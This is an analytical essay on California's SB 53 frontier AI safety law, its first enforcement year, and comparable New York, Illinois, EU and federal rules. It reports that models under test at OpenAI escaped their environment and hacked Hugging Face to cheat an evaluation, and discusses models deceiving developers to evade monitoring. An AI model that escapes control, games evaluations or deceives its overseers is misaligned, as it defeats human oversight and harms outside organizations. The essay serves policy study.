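Since January 1, 2026, California's attorney general has been able to sue a large AI developer for breaking its own safety framework. Before then, a developer that did so had to fear only the reaction of its employees, customers, investors and the press. The attorney general's new power comes from SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. The law lets developers decide what to promise in their frameworks.

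In SB 53's first year, a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law with several releases. Models being tested at OpenAI and other developers also broke into outside organizations' systems without triggering the law's duty to report. Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026, but the title of the complaint cites older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. He does not appear to have collected any fine under SB 53.

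### Which developers the law covers

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later training counts toward the total. If a developer used 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to refine it, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the law would apply.

Any company that has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. If it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has the full set of duties.

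| | Smaller frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Not required | Must write, publish, implement and comply with one |
| Report on each new model | Basic facts, such as intended uses | Also summaries of risk assessments and their results |
| Risks from the company's own use of its models | No report required | Confidential summaries to the state, normally every three months |
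| False statements | Banned if about catastrophic risk | Also banned if about following its framework |
| Serious incidents | Must report | Must report |
| Whistleblowers | No retaliation | Also an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalty | None in the act | Up to $1 million per violation |

The law therefore doesn't require a safety framework from a company with a very capable model and little revenue, but it does require one from a small laboratory owned by a large company, because the parent's revenue counts.

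The law deals only with catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. The definition excludes harm from information that was already publicly available elsewhere in a similar form.

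### What a framework must contain

A large developer's framework must describe the company's approach to ten matters. Several concern the if-then structure of the voluntary frameworks: how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what precautions it applies, and how it reviews both before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover the security of model weights, the response to incidents, the use of outside evaluators, and the internal management that puts all this into practice. It must explain how the developer takes account of recognized standards and when it updates the framework. Finally, it must address risk from the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

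These requirements do not set a minimum level of safety. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. On that reading, a developer could meet the requirement on outside evaluators by stating that it uses none.

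Suppose one developer promises to withhold any model that gives a biology student substantial help in making a pathogen. Another promises to withhold a model only if it could guide the student through every step without an expert's help. SB 53 allows both frameworks. If both companies release equally capable models that give substantial but incomplete help, only the first has broken the law. ISO 14001 also lets a plant choose its own targets, but the state does not fine a plant for missing them.

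Developers can also change their promises without anyone's approval. They must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days of making it. The law does not define an adequate justification. A developer could lower a safeguard on March 1, release a model on March 10 that could not have been released under the old version, and publish the change on March 31. The attorney general might argue that the published version still applied on March 10, but the law is unclear on this point.

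Even so, the duty to give reasons improves on voluntary practice. In 2025, xAI and Google DeepMind both loosened parts of their frameworks without a clear public justification.

### What developers must report

When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish summaries of the risk assessments its framework calls for, the results, and how much outsiders took part. It can put these in its model card or system card. It may remove details to protect trade secrets, security or public safety if it explains the removals where it safely can and keeps the full text for five years.

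Companies send summaries of the risks from internal use of their models to the California Office of Emergency Services. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders can't check whether a company assessed a model before its staff began using it.

Because the law relies so heavily on what developers write about themselves, it bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or a developer's management of it. It exempts statements that are both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. The exemption would probably cover an executive who relied on a careful but mistaken internal report to announce that the company had tested every model for biological risk. It would not cover an executive who knew that staff had skipped a test, or one who sincerely believed the claim but had no reasonable basis for it.

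Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
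- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm. If thieves copied the weights of a leading model, the developer would not have to report the theft on that ground until someone was hurt.

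The whistleblower provisions protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of these incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of the act, to the attorney general, to federal authorities, or to a manager or colleague with the power to deal with it. The provisions do not cover leaks to journalists. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence, a demanding standard, that it would have dismissed them anyway.

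Employees in other jobs must rely on California's general whistleblower law, and late amendments to the bill removed contractors from the new protections. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that the amendments had weakened safeguards that critics sought. The narrow definition matters because a developer's staff may be the only people who know that it has skipped a test.

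The size of a fine depends on how serious the violation is. Only the attorney general can seek one, so a watchdog group that spots a broken promise can complain but can't sue for the penalty. The law does not specify how to count violations. If a developer left the same assessment out of its reports on three models, the attorney general would probably try to count three violations.

### How the law became narrower

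Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had proposed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to adopt cybersecurity protections before training a covered model, to be able to shut the model down completely, and to take reasonable measures to prevent critical harm. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The attorney general could have asked a court to order a developer to stop. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check whether customers planned to train a covered model.

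Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the predecessor to SB 53. He wrote that a law focused on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, and he wanted rules based on evidence.

SB 53 answers the first objection no better than SB 1047 did, since it applies only above the same computing threshold and reserves its main duties for companies with high revenue. The legislature acknowledged in the act's findings that smaller companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may need further legislation. SB 53 differs from SB 1047 in how much it requires of the companies it covers.

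After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts for advice. The group, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, recommended disclosure, incident reporting and independent evaluation in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). It compared AI developers with tobacco companies, whose internal research on the dangers of smoking had stayed hidden from the public. In July 2025, Senator Wiener announced amendments to SB 53 based on this advice (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*).

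Amendments on September 5 then removed several of the bill's stronger provisions. The Assembly committee said the changes were needed to address opponents' concerns.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | Earlier draft of SB 53 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Compulsory | Compulsory from 2030 | Not required |
| Financial threshold | More than $100 million to train the model | $100 million in revenue | $500 million in revenue |
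| Who could update the law's scope | A new state board | The attorney general | The legislature, with advice from the Department of Technology |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for repeat offenses | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $10 million for a first offense involving a model that took $100 million of computing to train. Its penalties would have applied when a model had caused harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety, whereas SB 53 penalizes developers for breaking their commitments or failing to produce a required document, even if nobody is hurt.

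Legislators also limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that caused actual harm, made assessments of internal use confidential and added the good-faith exception. Anthropic supported the bill. Silicon Valley business groups opposed it, and OpenAI lobbied against it. Winshell (2025) concluded in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that industry lobbying had weakened the law. The loss of the audits probably mattered most, because outside auditors would have checked whether a company had followed its framework.

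### The first alleged breaches

The first public accusation came less than six weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, argued that OpenAI had broken its Preparedness Framework, originally a voluntary policy, when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The model had reached the framework's "high" threshold for cybersecurity risk. According to Fortune (2026), the group said that OpenAI did not appear to have put in place the safeguards against misalignment that the framework required at that level.

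OpenAI answered that the extra safeguards applied only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model lacked that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report released with the model. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked the ability, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led global tests of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, wrote on X that the text did not look ambiguous to him.

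The dispute shows how a developer can benefit from loose drafting without planning to. OpenAI gave its interpretation of its promise just when the promise might have delayed a release. The company had done nothing wrong if this was a clarification, but if it was a material change, the company owed the public a revised framework and a justification. Only a court could decide which it was, and only the attorney general could bring the case.

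In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for legal compliance. Its headings use both "systemic risk", the term in the European Union's AI Act, and "critical safety incident", the term in SB 53, so it appears to serve both jurisdictions. It covers four dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. OpenAI committed to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers for each danger, with matching safeguards. OpenAI said the document applies relevant parts of its existing approach to specific regulatory obligations.

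OpenAI also kept the Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, so it has two safety policies that measure risk on different scales. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the system cards for three releases between June and September 2026 contained no risk tiers. They gave results under the Preparedness Framework instead. The Midas Project says that framework has no assessment for loss of control, and has accused OpenAI of at least three further violations.

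OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It might argue that its Preparedness Framework results already summarize the assessments the law requires. That argument is weak if the compliance framework commits OpenAI to assessing loss of control and it did not do so. OpenAI might instead argue that it assigned the tiers without publishing them. It would then have followed its framework but might still have to publish a summary, because the law requires developers to summarize the assessments they carry out under their frameworks. The case that OpenAI left something out is stronger here than in February, because anyone can check that the tiers are missing.

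The Midas Project, a nonprofit, could make both accusations using only public documents. Critics of Responsible Care in the 1990s had little chance of doing that, because they could not compare companies' annual reports. The Midas Project found missing assessments and a doubtful interpretation, but it could not tell from a system card whether OpenAI had run its tests well or whether its safeguards worked. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, told Forlini that under the law "it's totally up to them to choose what the rules are".

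### When models under test entered outside systems

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The models were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on an evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days.

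Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* that these were serious failures of control at the companies the law was written for, yet none triggered a duty under it. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident voluntarily. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold.

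Under SB 53's definitions, losing control of a model is reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, and there were no reports of either. There was also no sign of harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk, which would require more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The provision on deceptive models comes closest to covering the case, because it does not require injury. But it would apply only if the models had deceived OpenAI to subvert its controls and their behavior showed materially increased catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute each of those conditions, and the developer judges them first, because it decides whether to file a report.

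The September 2025 amendments made this outcome more likely by limiting some categories to incidents that caused harm. The committee's summary does not include the earlier wording, so it is unclear whether that wording would have covered a break-in with no injuries.

The law also requires a developer to report incidents it discovers, but not to monitor for them. The attorney general alleges that OpenAI for weeks missed or ignored signs that its models had left the test environment, and that it learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face told the company. Even if the incident had qualified, the 15-day deadline would not have started until then.

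SB 53 does cover some activity inside a laboratory. A large developer's framework must address risks from internal use, including models that get around oversight, and the company must follow what it wrote. If it had promised to monitor every test constantly and did not, the attorney general could seek a fine even though the resulting incident was not reportable. Whether a fine is possible again depends on how much the company chose to promise. According to Constantin, Politico reported that the Hugging Face incident fell outside both the law's enforcement rules and its disclosure rules.

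LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* mentions two other incidents that have since come to light, one in May 2026 that OpenAI did not report and a June breach of an Australian government health portal that OpenAI may or may not have reported to the EU's AI Office. Californians would have no better way of finding out whether a company had reported an incident to the state, because SB 53 keeps individual incident reports out of public records.

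### Proposals to widen the law

In August 2026, OpenAI became the first major developer to ask California to strengthen SB 53. It proposed that the law cover models during training and evaluation and require developers to monitor them for potential serious incidents, which it described as conduct that could bypass another organization's security controls and compromise its confidential information. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity requirements throughout development.

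The proposal would fill the most obvious gap, because a developer that has to watch its models is more likely to discover an incident. But the definition closely follows what had just happened, so a model that shut down a hospital's computers without exposing confidential information might fall outside it.

OpenAI also had something to gain from the proposal. It had already paid for better security, which it said had come at "great cost" and delayed its research. Darren Kimura, an executive at another AI company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that competitors might not be able to absorb such costs as easily. Firms that have paid for a precaution often want their rivals to pay for it too. That is a reason to examine the details of the proposal, but the public can still benefit from monitoring.

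Pho reports that Wiener argued more broadly that Newsom had been wrong to reject the original bill, SB 1047, for a narrower one. SB 1047's duties would have begun before training, so they would have applied to models that OpenAI had not released. Outside auditors might also have noticed weak monitoring. It is much less certain that the bill would have prevented the break-in. The ability to shut a model down helps only if someone realizes it has escaped, and an auditor could have approved a test environment with a flaw that nobody had yet found.

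### The attorney general's lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco on November 16, 2026 (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by testing, without adequate safeguards, models it knew to be dangerous, and calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing state investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

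The state can use its unfair competition and nuisance laws without showing that more than 50 people were at risk. It can also ask the court to order changes in how OpenAI tests its models, whereas SB 53 provides only a fine for violating a framework. Because the unfair competition law covers business practices that violate other laws, a violation of SB 53 could still be part of the case. The legislature had allowed for such suits by stating that the act did not limit remedies under existing law.

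Part of the complaint resembles a claim that SB 53 was meant to allow. It alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran these tests under strict control and with constant oversight. If such statements concerned the company's management of catastrophic risk and were materially false, they could violate the act's ban on misleading statements, unless the good-faith exception applied. General law against deception prohibits similar conduct, so the new ban may add less than it appears to.

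### Arguments for and against the design

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives the main argument for starting with disclosure. AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench the wrong precautions, but waiting for certainty could leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. Developers design their own precautions, since they have most of the technical knowledge, and public bodies check the developers' claims.

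Anthropic's quick biology tests no longer show whether a model is dangerous, which illustrates the risk of setting rules too early. If a 2023 law had required such tests, companies might have kept running them long after they stopped being useful.

In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey similarly calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow, partly because it holds developers to their safety commitments. Brookings, another think tank, says that much of the law codifies what major companies already claimed to do, which makes those that did it and those that didn't compete under the same requirements.

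The July incidents are awkward for this argument. A law designed to inform future policy should have collected exactly this kind of evidence, but the public learned of the incidents because companies chose to disclose them. Ziosi and colleagues accept that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also call for better ways to evaluate models and for preparation for AI that fully automates AI research. One co-author, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, helped lead the governor's working group, so the report is partly a defense of its own authors' advice. He has since joined Anthropic.

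Critics doubt that a company's own disclosures can support good policy. Moses (2026) argues in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that developers' internal risk reports consistently underestimate threats and leave out important information. He adds that the state has no substantive standard that a model must meet before release. Johnston called the possible February violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little. On this view, the law could make a weak framework look official.

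One event in 2026 suggests that a framework can still affect a developer's conduct. In August, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a critical cybersecurity threshold, and it paused some internal work until it had stronger security controls, which is how a framework is supposed to work. But the pause came within weeks of a very public failure, so it is impossible to tell how much the framework, SB 53 and embarrassment each contributed.

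### What the state can check

The Office of Emergency Services must review developers' incident reports and receive their confidential summaries of internal risks. The act gives it no power to inspect a laboratory or test a model. From January 2027, the office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report on incidents, and the attorney general must send them one on whistleblowers' complaints. Both reports will combine the information and remove names, so a reader might learn that there were six incidents but not whether one company was responsible for all of them. The Department of Technology's first advice on which developers the law should cover is due by January 1, 2027.

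California has begun to create a market for outside audits of AI companies. One law, SB 813, sets up a voluntary system in which the state approves auditors called independent verification organizations. If someone later sues an audited company over harm from its AI, the audit is relevant to the company's liability but does not decide it. The criteria for approving auditors are due in May 2027. Another law, AB 1405, will require AI auditors to register and meet standards of independence from 2029. Neither law requires a developer to have an audit.

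Voluntary audits could attract mainly developers that expect to pass. They might also repeat the weakness of Responsible Care's audits if auditors check only whether a company has followed its procedures, not whether its models are safe. The registry's independence standards could reduce another familiar problem, auditors' reliance on business from the companies they inspect, but those standards are more than two years away.

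In September 2026, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up this work and to recommend whether California should require independent verification, auditors placed inside companies, emergency shutdown mechanisms and wider incident reporting. Several of these ideas had been in SB 1047. The recommendations were due on November 16, the day Bonta sued OpenAI, and the state had not released them when Moses wrote his overview.

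New requirements could still take time. California bills usually take effect the following January. A bill can take effect sooner if it has an urgency clause, which requires a two-thirds vote. Other faster routes include a budget measure, an executive order or emergency powers. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law preempts it, and Moses notes that a Justice Department task force is already targeting California's AI laws.

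## New York, Illinois and the European Union: other ways to bind developers

From January 1, 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have followed their own safety frameworks. It is the first American state to do so. New York's law takes effect a year earlier and closely follows California's SB 53, but it lets a state office add to developers' duties. The European Union gives its regulator far more power, including the power to order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model.

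All three arrangements are too new to have measured results, so for now only their designs can be compared.

| | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 1, 2027 | Framework and audit: January 1, 2028 | Duties: August 2, 2025; fines: August 2, 2026 |
| Minimum standard for managing risk | None | None | General duty in the AI Act, with detailed criteria in a voluntary code |
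| Outside check | None | Annual audit of compliance | Outside evaluators for developers that sign the code, with exceptions |
| Regulator's power | Can require more reporting | Receives reports | Can order safeguards or withdraw a model |
| Maximum fine | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Rewriting the framework | Publish the change and reasons within 30 days | Same as New York | Signatories send the change and reasons to the regulator within five business days |

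### New York: an office that can write rules

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026). The law firm Fisher Phillips describes the revised law as narrower and less punitive than the version legislators passed the previous June.

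The amended text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repeats much of SB 53 and requires a framework to cover the same ten matters. But New York developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each one, while SB 53 requires them to describe only their approach. The stricter wording might help the attorney general challenge a three-page framework that states only good intentions, but it would not help against a long, precise one that sets its danger thresholds too high.

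The more important difference is a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The office can write rules to implement the act and can consider further reporting requirements, such as making developers submit their frameworks. California would usually need a new law to do the same.

If the office required developers to submit the test results behind each threshold, it might discover that a company had set its cyberattack threshold just above its newest model's score. The office could ask for an explanation, and perhaps require the company to publish one, but the act does not expressly let the office reject the threshold.

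The office will at least know which companies it must oversee, unlike OSHA when it introduced its process safety rule. No large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement that names its main owners and contacts. Developers also share the office's running costs. A company that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus whatever it owes.

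Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. But New York and Illinois both copied California's definition of an incident, so OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face would probably not have counted as one in any of the three states.

### Illinois: an auditor with access to the records

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on July 6, 2026. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) call the law's audit requirement a significant step beyond the California and New York laws. Some parts, including the whistleblower protections, take effect in January 2027. The framework and audit duties begin a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

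Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether a developer has met its framework and disclosure duties, including the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the developer may ban copying and require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The auditor's report must say whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material departures and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

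An auditor could find breaches that outsiders would miss. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to do 200 hours of expert testing for biological risks before each release, but stops after 40. In its published system card, it reports only that experts tested the model. The Midas Project could not detect the shortfall from public documents, but an auditor with the testing records could. The attorney general could then use the auditor's report to seek a fine.

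The auditor doesn't have to judge whether 200 hours is enough. Audits under Responsible Care had a similar limit and no detectable effect on emissions or accidents. Illinois's audits may do better because auditors will check specific promises, and breaking one is illegal. How much they help depends on how precise the promises are, and a developer that expects an audit has another reason to make them vague.

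To help keep auditors independent, the law also bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as under Responsible Care. The auditor must show competence but doesn't need a license.

Fines in New York and Illinois are small for the companies most likely to pay them. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in $3 million about every half hour. Fines for several violations could add up, and the publicity might hurt more than the fine, but the fine alone gives such a company little reason to delay a profitable model.

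Levi and colleagues call the state laws an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine calls them "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard. The second description is more accurate for frameworks, because a company could write one document for all three states. It could also apply the 72-hour reporting deadline and the Illinois audit everywhere.

### The European Union: a choice with a duty behind it

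The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These duties apply whether or not a company signs the code of practice that 13 independent experts wrote to help companies comply. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

A company that signs the code can rely on the safety chapter to show that it meets its duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that doesn't sign must show compliance by other means. For example, a signatory can defend its testing for cyberattack risks by showing that it followed the code. A developer that hasn't signed could test differently but would have to persuade the Commission that its method satisfied the law. A chemical firm that stayed out of Responsible Care had no comparable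 duty to meet the program's aims another way.

Signatories still set many of their own thresholds, but the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, can question whether their frameworks meet the code's criteria. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission can evaluate a model itself. It can also order a developer to comply, order it to add safeguards against a serious systemic risk, or restrict or withdraw the model. No American state gives a regulator this power over a weak framework.

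The possible fines are also much larger. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, or 500 times the maximum for one repeat violation in New York or Illinois. The act gave the Commission the power to impose these fines only from August 2026, about four months ago. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that companies that sign the code could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. That would be sensible if signatories were safer than other developers. If they aren't, the European Commission could repeat the mistake that American workplace inspectors may have made when they planned fewer inspections of Responsible Care members.

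### Whether the careful companies signed

The European Commission lists 21 signatories of the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets its other duties. The company said it supports AI safety but considers the copyright provisions "an over-reach", according to Legal60's *Elon Musk’s xAI to sign European Union’s safety and security code*.

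Meta refused to sign any of the EU's code of practice. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, said the code created legal uncertainties and went "far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Euronews, 2025). The major Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek have not signed either, according to the reference article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

SaferAI's 2025 scores for developers' frameworks are a rough test of whether the more careful companies signed. The seven scored companies that signed at least the safety chapter averaged 21%, and the five that didn't averaged about 16%. Anthropic and OpenAI account for the whole gap, since the other five signatories also averaged 16%. Meta refused to sign but also scored 21%.

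The comparison is weak because the scores measure written promises, and some companies that didn't sign may not offer a model in Europe that the safety chapter covers. Still, it gives no sign that the developers that signed were more careful than those that didn't. The companies explained their decisions in terms of legal certainty, copyright and the cost of regulation. Google signed while warning that the act and the code could slow AI development in Europe, and OpenAI saw the code as a practical way to meet the rules, according to The Decoder.

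Mistral AI signed the EU code after failing to publish the framework it had promised at the Seoul summit. This could be adverse selection, with a laggard joining for the label. But even without signing, Mistral would have had to comply with the AI Act's safety duties for any model advanced enough to fall under them. If signing leads it to produce a proper framework, the code will have improved the company when its unenforced Seoul promise did not. Signing did not guarantee a stronger public framework at xAI, which dropped its specific thresholds weeks after announcing that it would sign.

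### Federal bills that would replace the state laws

Congress could override state AI laws before anyone learns whether they worked. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft includes a preemption clause that would restrict state AI laws for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal plan yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged it harmful overall because it would override so much state law.

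Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. It was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation preferred the bill to the June draft but did not endorse it as written.

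The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is a bill that would require large developers, under federal law, to write, publish and comply with a framework and to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they did. It goes further than any state by directing a Commerce Department official to set minimum requirements for frameworks and review them annually. Developers could still revise their frameworks, publishing their reasons within 30 days, but they could not lawfully go below the federal minimum.

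The largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a licensed verifier to judge whether their frameworks and safeguards were adequate. Verifiers would have to show that they were independent of the industry. They would have a reason to be strict, because a verifier could lose its license if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. This would not apply if the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

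The bill counts protection as adequate if it ensures that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. This is a real but lenient standard, because a developer that predicts enormous medical benefits could use them to justify a substantial chance of disaster, and its estimates of both would be largely guesswork.

The bill would also count any loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt, which would close the gap that the Hugging Face break-in exposed. But the Commerce Department could only raise the computing and financial thresholds for coverage, not lower them. If developers learn to train dangerous models with less computing, only Congress could bring those models under the law.

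In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarizes the bill's system of independent evaluators, who would register with the Commerce Department and could take payment from developers. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 treats as catastrophic.

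Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft bill and the FRONTIER Act would both override the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier AI. Anthropic's draft would therefore remove the state duties to follow a framework. Unless the final text replaced them with a federal duty, a developer that broke its framework might face no legal consequence for that breach alone.

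Hashim also reports that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for safe models. The department could block a model only by persuading a federal court, which would not defer to the department's judgment or the evaluators'. Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. But Hashim considers the draft's provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's.

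Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered that the power to halt a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model first and argue in court afterwards, because some AI disasters could be irreversible. He added that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the company.

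Cimino said that Anthropic would revise the preemption language to make clear that states kept an important role. His two examples were setting standards for independent evaluators and regulating a developer's ability to shut down a model. Neither power would let a state enforce a developer's own framework.

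## What the cases predict for compulsory AI safety frameworks

The older programs suggest an encouraging argument for the new AI laws:

1. Voluntary safety programs failed.
2. They failed because nobody punished members that broke their promises.
3. The new laws punish AI developers that break their promises.
4. Developers' safety frameworks will therefore work.

Developers will probably publish the documents that the laws require and keep more of the promises that outsiders can check. Responsible Care and ISO 14001 give much less reason to expect that developers will make stricter promises or take expensive precautions that outsiders can't see.

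### Whether a lack of penalties was the problem

Voluntary programs seem to have done some good, so it is too sweeping to say they failed. Responsible Care may have prevented accidents, plants certified to ISO 14001 did slightly better than similar uncertified ones, and Toffel and Short linked self-policing to fewer toxic releases at plants with clean records. *Motivating without Mandates*, a survey of research on voluntary environmental programs, concludes that the benefits researchers detected were generally small. The most effective programs operated under pressure from communities and the threat of regulation. No one has measured the effects of voluntary AI frameworks, so calling them a failure is an assumption.

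Aragón-Correa, Marcus and Vogel (2020) reviewed research on both approaches in *The Effects of Mandatory and Voluntary Regulatory Pressures on Firms’ Environmental Strategies*. They found that compulsory regulation typically has a strong, positive influence on firms' environmental performance, while voluntary pressure alone is unlikely to achieve much. This favors codification in general, but SB 53 is only partly compulsory. A developer must have a framework and follow it, but chooses most of what the framework promises. It is unclear which of the two findings applies to promises that a company chooses but must then keep by law.

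The evidence at most suggests that older programs failed because they lacked penalties. The Peach Bottom nuclear plant replaced many of its managers only after a regulator closed it, and programs that could expel members avoided attracting dirty firms. But King and Lenox could not test their explanation of Responsible Care's failure, because every member faced the same weak rules. A company could also follow the program's pollution code without reducing its emissions, so fining companies that broke the code might have changed very little.

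Legislators have turned industry practice into law before. *Management-Based Strategies* (Coglianese and Nash, 2006) points out that Responsible Care had much in common with accident rules that Congress added to the Clean Air Act. Those rules required firms to list their hazardous chemicals, work out how a catastrophe might happen, and write and carry out a plan to prevent it. OSHA's process safety rule and the offshore drilling rule followed the same pattern. Nobody has cleanly measured whether any of these laws reduced accidents, so there is no direct evidence that adding the penalties the voluntary programs lacked would work.

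### What a fine is worth to a large developer

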